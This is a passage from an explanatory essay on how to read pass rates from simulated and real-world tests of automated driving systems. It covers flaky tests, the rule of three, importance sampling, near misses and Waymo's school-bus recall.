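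A shared perception fault has the same effect. Suppose an ADS can't recognize 5% of the pedestrian models in a simulator, and hits any pedestrian it doesn't recognize. If the tester picks one model at random and uses it in all 59 runs, there is still a 95% chance that every run passes. If the tester picks a new model at random for each run, that chance falls to about 5%. Making tests more repeatable can make them less informative. To reduce randomness in CARLA, Amini and colleagues fixed the type, shape and size of the other vehicles in each test. Repeating such a test can't reveal that the ADS fails to recognize some other vehicle type.

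The reruns by Huai and colleagues show how strongly results can depend on the scenario. They reran 658 Apollo scenarios that had ended in a collision, nine times each. About 88% of the collisions recurred in any one rerun. In 471 scenarios (72%), the collision recurred all nine times, whereas only about 32% would have done so if every scenario had the same 88% chance each time. The other 187 scenarios were much less predictable. When a failure always occurs in a given scenario, computing time is better spent on trying more scenarios than on repeating the same ones.

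For the unpredictable ones, the researchers recorded the messages that Apollo's modules exchanged and reconstructed the planner's inputs. Replaying these inputs reproduced the faulty plan in all 658 scenarios, so a developer can check whether a change to the planner fixes it. This works only for planning faults, because the replay leaves out the sensors.

### Discarding flaky tests

Researchers sometimes discard flaky tests to keep their data clean, as Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues did in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022). This makes sense if the variation comes from a broken simulation, but the variation often has other causes. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests. Only one showed something physically impossible, when the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11, the control of a vehicle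 became unstable, for example when the ego vehicle started spinning. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with different outcomes, including collisions that happened in some runs but not others.

In their counts for BeamNG's autopilot, 744 tests failed the check on distance to other vehicles at least once in ten runs, and 744 tests both passed and failed it. The two numbers also match on each of the other three checks. If these are the same tests, as seems likely, every test that failed also passed at least once, and discarding the flaky tests would have removed every failure.

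Developers can investigate a flaky failure by shortening the test that produced it. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) cut parts out of a failing test and rerun what remains several times to check statistically that the same failure still occurs. The shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals, which makes the cause easier to find. Valle and colleagues tried the method on lift-control software, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm, but not on a car.

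When a simulation really has broken, the tester can mark that run as invalid and keep the rest of the test. Testers have to check passing runs for faults too. If engineers review only the collisions and remove those that look like simulator faults, runs that passed because of a fault will stay in the record, and the pass rate will be too high.

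## What a record of passes says about rare failures

A pass rate alone can't show whether a vehicle is safe enough, because safety also depends on how often the scenario occurs on the road. Hitting one in every 1,000 pedestrians who step out would be intolerable if pedestrians stepped out every hour, but would matter far less if one stepped out only once in a car's lifetime. Myers and Saigol use both the pass rate and the scenario's frequency to turn the results of many runs into a single verdict.

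### From a tolerable rate to an acceptable share

In their method, a regulator sets λ, the highest tolerable rate of outcomes at or above a given severity level. Someone also has to estimate the exposure, e, which is how often the scenario occurs per hour of driving. The acceptable share of runs with such an outcome is

acceptable share = λ / e

Suppose the regulator tolerates one serious collision in 10 million hours, and a pedestrian steps out in front of a typical car once every 50 hours. Then λ is 0.0000001, e is 0.02, and the acceptable share is 0.000005, or one run in 200,000. For minor collisions, the regulator might tolerate a rate 100 times higher, which raises the acceptable share to one run in 2,000.

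If the exposure estimate is wrong, the limit is wrong by the same factor. If pedestrians really step out every 5 hours, the limit for serious collisions should have been one run in 2 million. The runs also have to represent real driving, so Myers and Saigol give each concrete scenario a probability that approximates how often it occurs in reality, and the tester draws runs according to those probabilities.

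The limit applies to each functional scenario separately, so the total tolerated risk grows with the number of scenarios. A vehicle exactly at the limit in 200 scenarios would have a serious collision every 50,000 hours. An engineer could split one scenario into two, such as pedestrians from the left and from the right. Each half then has half the exposure and twice the acceptable share, so the two together are allowed twice the original risk, although the vehicle has not changed. A regulator would therefore need to control how finely developers divide their scenarios, or limit the total risk.

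### The rule of three

A tester who sees no collisions still has to work out how high the true rate could be. The usual convention is to rule out any collision probability p that would make n clean, independent runs less than 5% likely. By the earlier formula for repeated runs, the boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 1%.

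The table applies the rule to the limit of one serious collision in 10 million hours.

| How often the scenario occurs | Acceptable share | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Every 50 hours | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Every 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Common scenarios need the most runs, because a small chance of failure adds up when the vehicle meets the scenario every hour. A single collision also raises the number of runs needed from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or from 30 million to 47 million.

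Amini and colleagues needed 12 minutes per run for Transfuser. At that rate, 30 million runs would take one computer about 680 years, or 10,000 computers 25 days. A large developer could afford that much computing. Making the runs independent is harder, since millions of runs may share the same few pedestrian models.

Tests on a real track are far fewer. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 at Mcity with a dummy car and a dummy child, and it passed all ten cases. For so few runs, the exact formula is better than the approximation, and it gives an upper limit of 26% for the collision rate. The researchers describe these tests as a demonstration of the method, and ten passes can't support much more than that.

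### Two opposite burdens of proof

Myers and Saigol describe two ways to test whether a vehicle meets its limit. The tester can assume the vehicle is too dangerous and look for enough evidence to reject that assumption, or assume it is safe enough and look for evidence that it isn't.

One example is a scenario that occurs on most journeys, where the acceptable rate of severe outcomes is one in 10 million runs. That rate is based on an estimate of about 1.7 fatal crashes per 10 million hours of driving in Britain. The vehicle then completes 10 million simulated runs.

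Suppose the limit is one severe outcome per 10 million runs. Completing 10 million runs without one is not enough to reject the assumption that the vehicle is too dangerous, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would do so 37% of the time, far above the 5% threshold. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be three times the limit. It would take about 30 million clean runs to show that the rate is below the limit.

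If the vehicle has two severe outcomes, the tester might want to reject the assumption that it is safe enough. Myers and Saigol give a probability of 0.18 for this case, but that is the chance of exactly two severe outcomes. The test should use the chance of two or more, because a worse result would also count against the vehicle. The later version of their paper has the same figure.

| Severe outcomes in 10 million runs | Chance of exactly this many at the limit | Chance of this many or more |
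|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

The correct probability for two failures is 0.26. Myers and Saigol conclude that zero to two failures would be inconclusive, but three would be too, so the tester needs four to reject the vehicle. The correction strengthens their point that a tester can conclude very little from 10 million runs.

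The choice between the tests determines whether this uncertainty mainly holds back safe vehicles or lets dangerous ones through. If a regulator presumes danger and requires 30 million clean runs, a vehicle twice as safe as the limit would pass only 22% of the time, so most vehicles that safe would need more testing. If the regulator presumes safety and uses 10 million runs, a vehicle three times as dangerous as the limit would avoid rejection 65% of the time. The presumption of safety also gives developers a reason to test less, since a vehicle with no test runs can't fail.

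Since trial driving can't settle the question before mass deployment, Popov and colleagues argue that developers need another basis for confidence. For severe outcomes too rare to measure, Myers and Saigol suggest a separate checker like the one Koopman described, because engineers can verify its constraints more easily.

### Making rare events common

Testers learn little from most simulated driving, because a mature automated driving system rarely fails on an empty road. They can instead use importance sampling, which means running dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality and then correcting the results for the difference in frequency.

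Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrians who step out does so at close range, and the vehicle hits 10% of those and none of the others. The true collision rate is 1 in 10,000. If a tester samples 10,000 runs in which close-range cases are as common as on real roads, about ten will be at close range. The tester will see one collision on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Suppose the tester makes half of the runs close-range. Each run gets a weight equal to its type's share of runs on the road divided by that type's share in the test.

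| | Close range | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the road | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each run | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected collisions | 500 | 0 |

The estimated rate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. It is based on about 500 collisions instead of one, so chance typically shifts it by only about 4%.

The method depends on the tester knowing which situations are dangerous. If the vehicle also hits one in 10,000 of the other pedestrians, perhaps because it fails to recognize an unusual coat, the true rate doubles to about 0.0002. The 5,000 ordinary runs would contain no such collision 61% of the time, and the tester would then report half the true rate. A single such collision would triple the estimate because of its large weight.

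For the same reason, a vehicle with a clean record in hard cases still needs testing in easy ones. With no collisions at all in this example, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/5,000, or 0.0006, on the collision rate among ordinary pedestrians, however well the vehicle does at close range. A tester could lower that bound only by assuming that a vehicle that handles the hard cases also handles the easy ones, and Li and colleagues found driving systems for which this is false.

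Myers and Saigol use a simpler approach. They allow extra runs for demanding functional scenarios but sample representatively within each one, so the results need no weights. This works best if the runs within a scenario are about equally difficult.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

Mcity's second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, applies importance sampling to whole trips instead of single manoeuvres. Liu and colleagues first built a simulation of ordinary human traffic, in which drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 per million miles in five years of Michigan crash data. They then trained some of the simulated vehicles to make dangerous moves at critical moments, which produced many more crashes per mile. They corrected the estimated crash rate for this extra danger.

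Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 simulated laps of a route with roundabouts, traffic lights and an unprotected left turn. The simulations took around 936 hours. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The human rate is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash every 333,000 miles, so the software crashed about 1,000 times as often.

Ordinary simulation would soon have exposed a vehicle that crashes this often, so importance sampling matters more for a safer one. By the rule of three, a vehicle would need to drive about a million miles in ordinary traffic without a crash to show that it crashes no more often than people do, and far more to show the same for fatal crashes.

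The test also revealed faults that a fixed set of scenarios could easily miss. In one small roundabout, the software got permanently stuck if another car edged in at a particular position, and its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. A more dangerous fault was that the ego vehicle, when it had priority, didn't slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path.

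The researchers bypassed perception and gave the software the exact position of every object, so the crash rate reflects prediction, planning and control, and no crash can have come from a missed detection. The estimate also assumes that simulated drivers make dangerous moves about as often as real ones, because the weights come from those probabilities. The match in overall crash rates supports this assumption but doesn't confirm it for each kind of move.

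### Near misses

Myers and Saigol suggest that where serious outcomes such as crashes are too rare to measure, the rate of less serious ones, such as near misses, is still useful. They cite a common principle in health and safety management, that the rate of minor accidents correlates with the rate of major ones. A tester could, for example, count how often the vehicle's safety margins become too small on an empty road.

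If near misses are 100 times as common as crashes, a tester can measure their rate with about a hundredth of the runs needed to measure the crash rate. Converting the near-miss rate into a crash rate requires knowing how many near misses there are per crash. Myers and Saigol's source for the relationship between near misses and accidents is a British report on workplace accidents in the 1990s, and there is no strong reason to expect the same relationship in driving software.

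The pedestrian example shows how the ratio of near misses to collisions can change. A blind car at 12 m/s hits a pedestrian who steps out between 20 and 28 m ahead. Between 28 and 36 m, it passes behind the pedestrian with less than 1 m to spare. If distances are spread evenly between 20 and 100 m, collisions and near misses each make up 10% of runs, so counting near misses gives little earlier warning. A human driver who notices the pedestrian late will usually brake or swerve at the last moment, which turns many potential collisions into near misses, but an ADS that never detects the pedestrian does neither.

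The Mcity results allow a rough comparison. Liu and colleagues sorted the collision-free runs into five categories, of which "aggressive" is the least cautious. The table shows the aggressive share of those runs in the first phase of each test, before the paths of the ego vehicle and the other road user conflict. It covers six of the 14 competencies, including the clearest agreements and disagreements.

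| Competency | Runs with a collision | Aggressive share of the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% | 100% |
| Oncoming vehicle in the lane | 71% | 55% |
| Vehicle turning left across the path | 56% | 0% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% | 98% |
| Vehicle turning right into the path | 3% | 47% |
| Vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 0% | 51% |

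Aggressive driving was associated with collisions in the pedestrian and roundabout tests. But a tester who looked only at the collision-free runs would have wrongly judged the left-turning vehicle safe and the drifting vehicle risky. Because the tests differ in difficulty, this is weak evidence about near misses in general, but it does show that a tester shouldn't assume the same ratio of near misses to collisions in every situation.

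Whether a run counts as a near miss also depends on the definition. In 150 runs with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, Autoware.Universe had no collisions. In six of them, it entered the crossing area less than a second after the pedestrian had left. That timing suggests a near miss, but while approaching, it never came closer to the pedestrian than 4.48 m, measured along the road.

Near misses are most useful as a reason to investigate. If the vehicle came within half a metre of someone, an engineer can check whether it detected them. A missed detection is a fault even if the crash rate is unknown.

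### Lucky passes on a different road

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often the vehicle collides under the test conditions. It does not directly bound how often the vehicle fails to detect a hazard, which can be much more often because the vehicle can miss a hazard and still pass by luck.

Suppose a vehicle completes 30 million runs without a collision, with a pedestrian stepping out between 20 and 100 m ahead in each. It always avoids the pedestrians it detects, and it is equally likely to fail to detect one at any distance. Its collision rate is below about one in 10 million. But an undetected pedestrian at these distances has a 90% chance of escaping by luck, as calculated earlier, so the vehicle could be failing to detect one pedestrian in a million.

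That chance is only 20% in the earlier district, where distances are 20 to 30 m. The 30 million passes would not have ruled out a collision rate there as high as eight in 10 million, which is eight times the limit.

The only runs that help a tester judge detection are those in which a missed detection would have led to a collision. In this example, those are the runs with distances between 20 and 28 m, which make up a tenth of the total. The tester therefore has 3 million informative runs, and a car that detected nothing would have passed the other 27 million.

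If simulated pedestrians step out at different distances from the car than real ones do, reweighting the runs can correct for the difference, provided the log records the distance in each run. Reweighting can't correct for a source of luck that nobody recorded or thought to vary, such as simulated pedestrians who always wait for the car. Testers who can see the list of objects the car detected can instead apply the rule of three to missed detections. If there are no misses in 30 million runs, they can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 10 million. That limit doesn't depend on where pedestrians step out, as long as distance doesn't affect detection.

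### Passes from older software

A software update also weakens a record of passes, because the new version may drive differently. If a developer has 30 million clean runs spread evenly over ten releases, only 3 million of them tested the current one. The upper limit those runs place on its failure rate is ten times higher than 30 million would give. The older runs count only if the developer can show that later changes didn't affect the behaviour in question.

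In simulation, developers can rerun old scenarios on new software, which they can't do with miles driven on real roads. But this finds a new fault only if the scenario library contains a situation that triggers it and the oracle checks for the resulting behaviour.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how an update can undermine a long record. In its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, reports that Waymo's automated driving system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million each week. On 22 September, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and thought it very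 likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall report filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the automated driving system predicts what other road users intend to do, and the software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on. The features had not caused this before the release.

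The cars drove the 100 million miles before the update, so those miles were no evidence about this fault. The first known incident came about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. Waymo counted 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

### After the school-bus fix

Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", according to NHTSA's recall report. The report gives no details of that validation. Cars continued to pass stopped school buses afterwards, though some of the early evidence is ambiguous. A letter from the Austin school district in NHTSA's investigation file lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after 5 November, but some of those five cars may not yet have had the correction.

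In early December, the district gave Waymo seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, Waymo described its work with the district as collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, and said its performance had improved materially since the update (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

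A later incident had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked the assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, titled *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simulation that tests only the driving software can't reveal such a mistake, so the tester would have to include the assistant's possible answers in the scenario.

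In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had been adequate. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The correction may still have lowered the rate of incidents, because almost a year passed between the correction and the new inquiry, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months beforehand. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

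After a correction passed its developer's validation, there were more violations of the kind it should have prevented. This doesn't show that the correction passed by luck. In the incidents that the recall report covers, the cars were stopping or had stopped for the bus and then made a bad decision, so a check for timely detection would probably have passed them. A different Waymo recall, in July 2026, may have involved a detection failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists failure to recognize a construction zone as one possible reason why cars drove into closed-off areas of freeways at speed, along with giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

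A collision-only check would have passed every incident in the 2025 recall. Waymo pointed out in the recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That may be why nobody was hurt, but the lack of collisions doesn't prove it. In one Austin incident, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter to Waymo.

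The Austin figures also show how much driving is needed to test a correction. The district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, two weeks without a violation would have happened by chance only 5% of the time, so two clean weeks would have been good evidence that the correction had reduced violations, but not that it had eliminated them. If the correction had prevented 90% of violations, leaving 0.15 a week, two clean weeks would still have been 74% likely. To show that the rate was below 0.15 a week, Waymo would have needed about 20 clean weeks of school, with the same amount of driving near buses and no further software changes.
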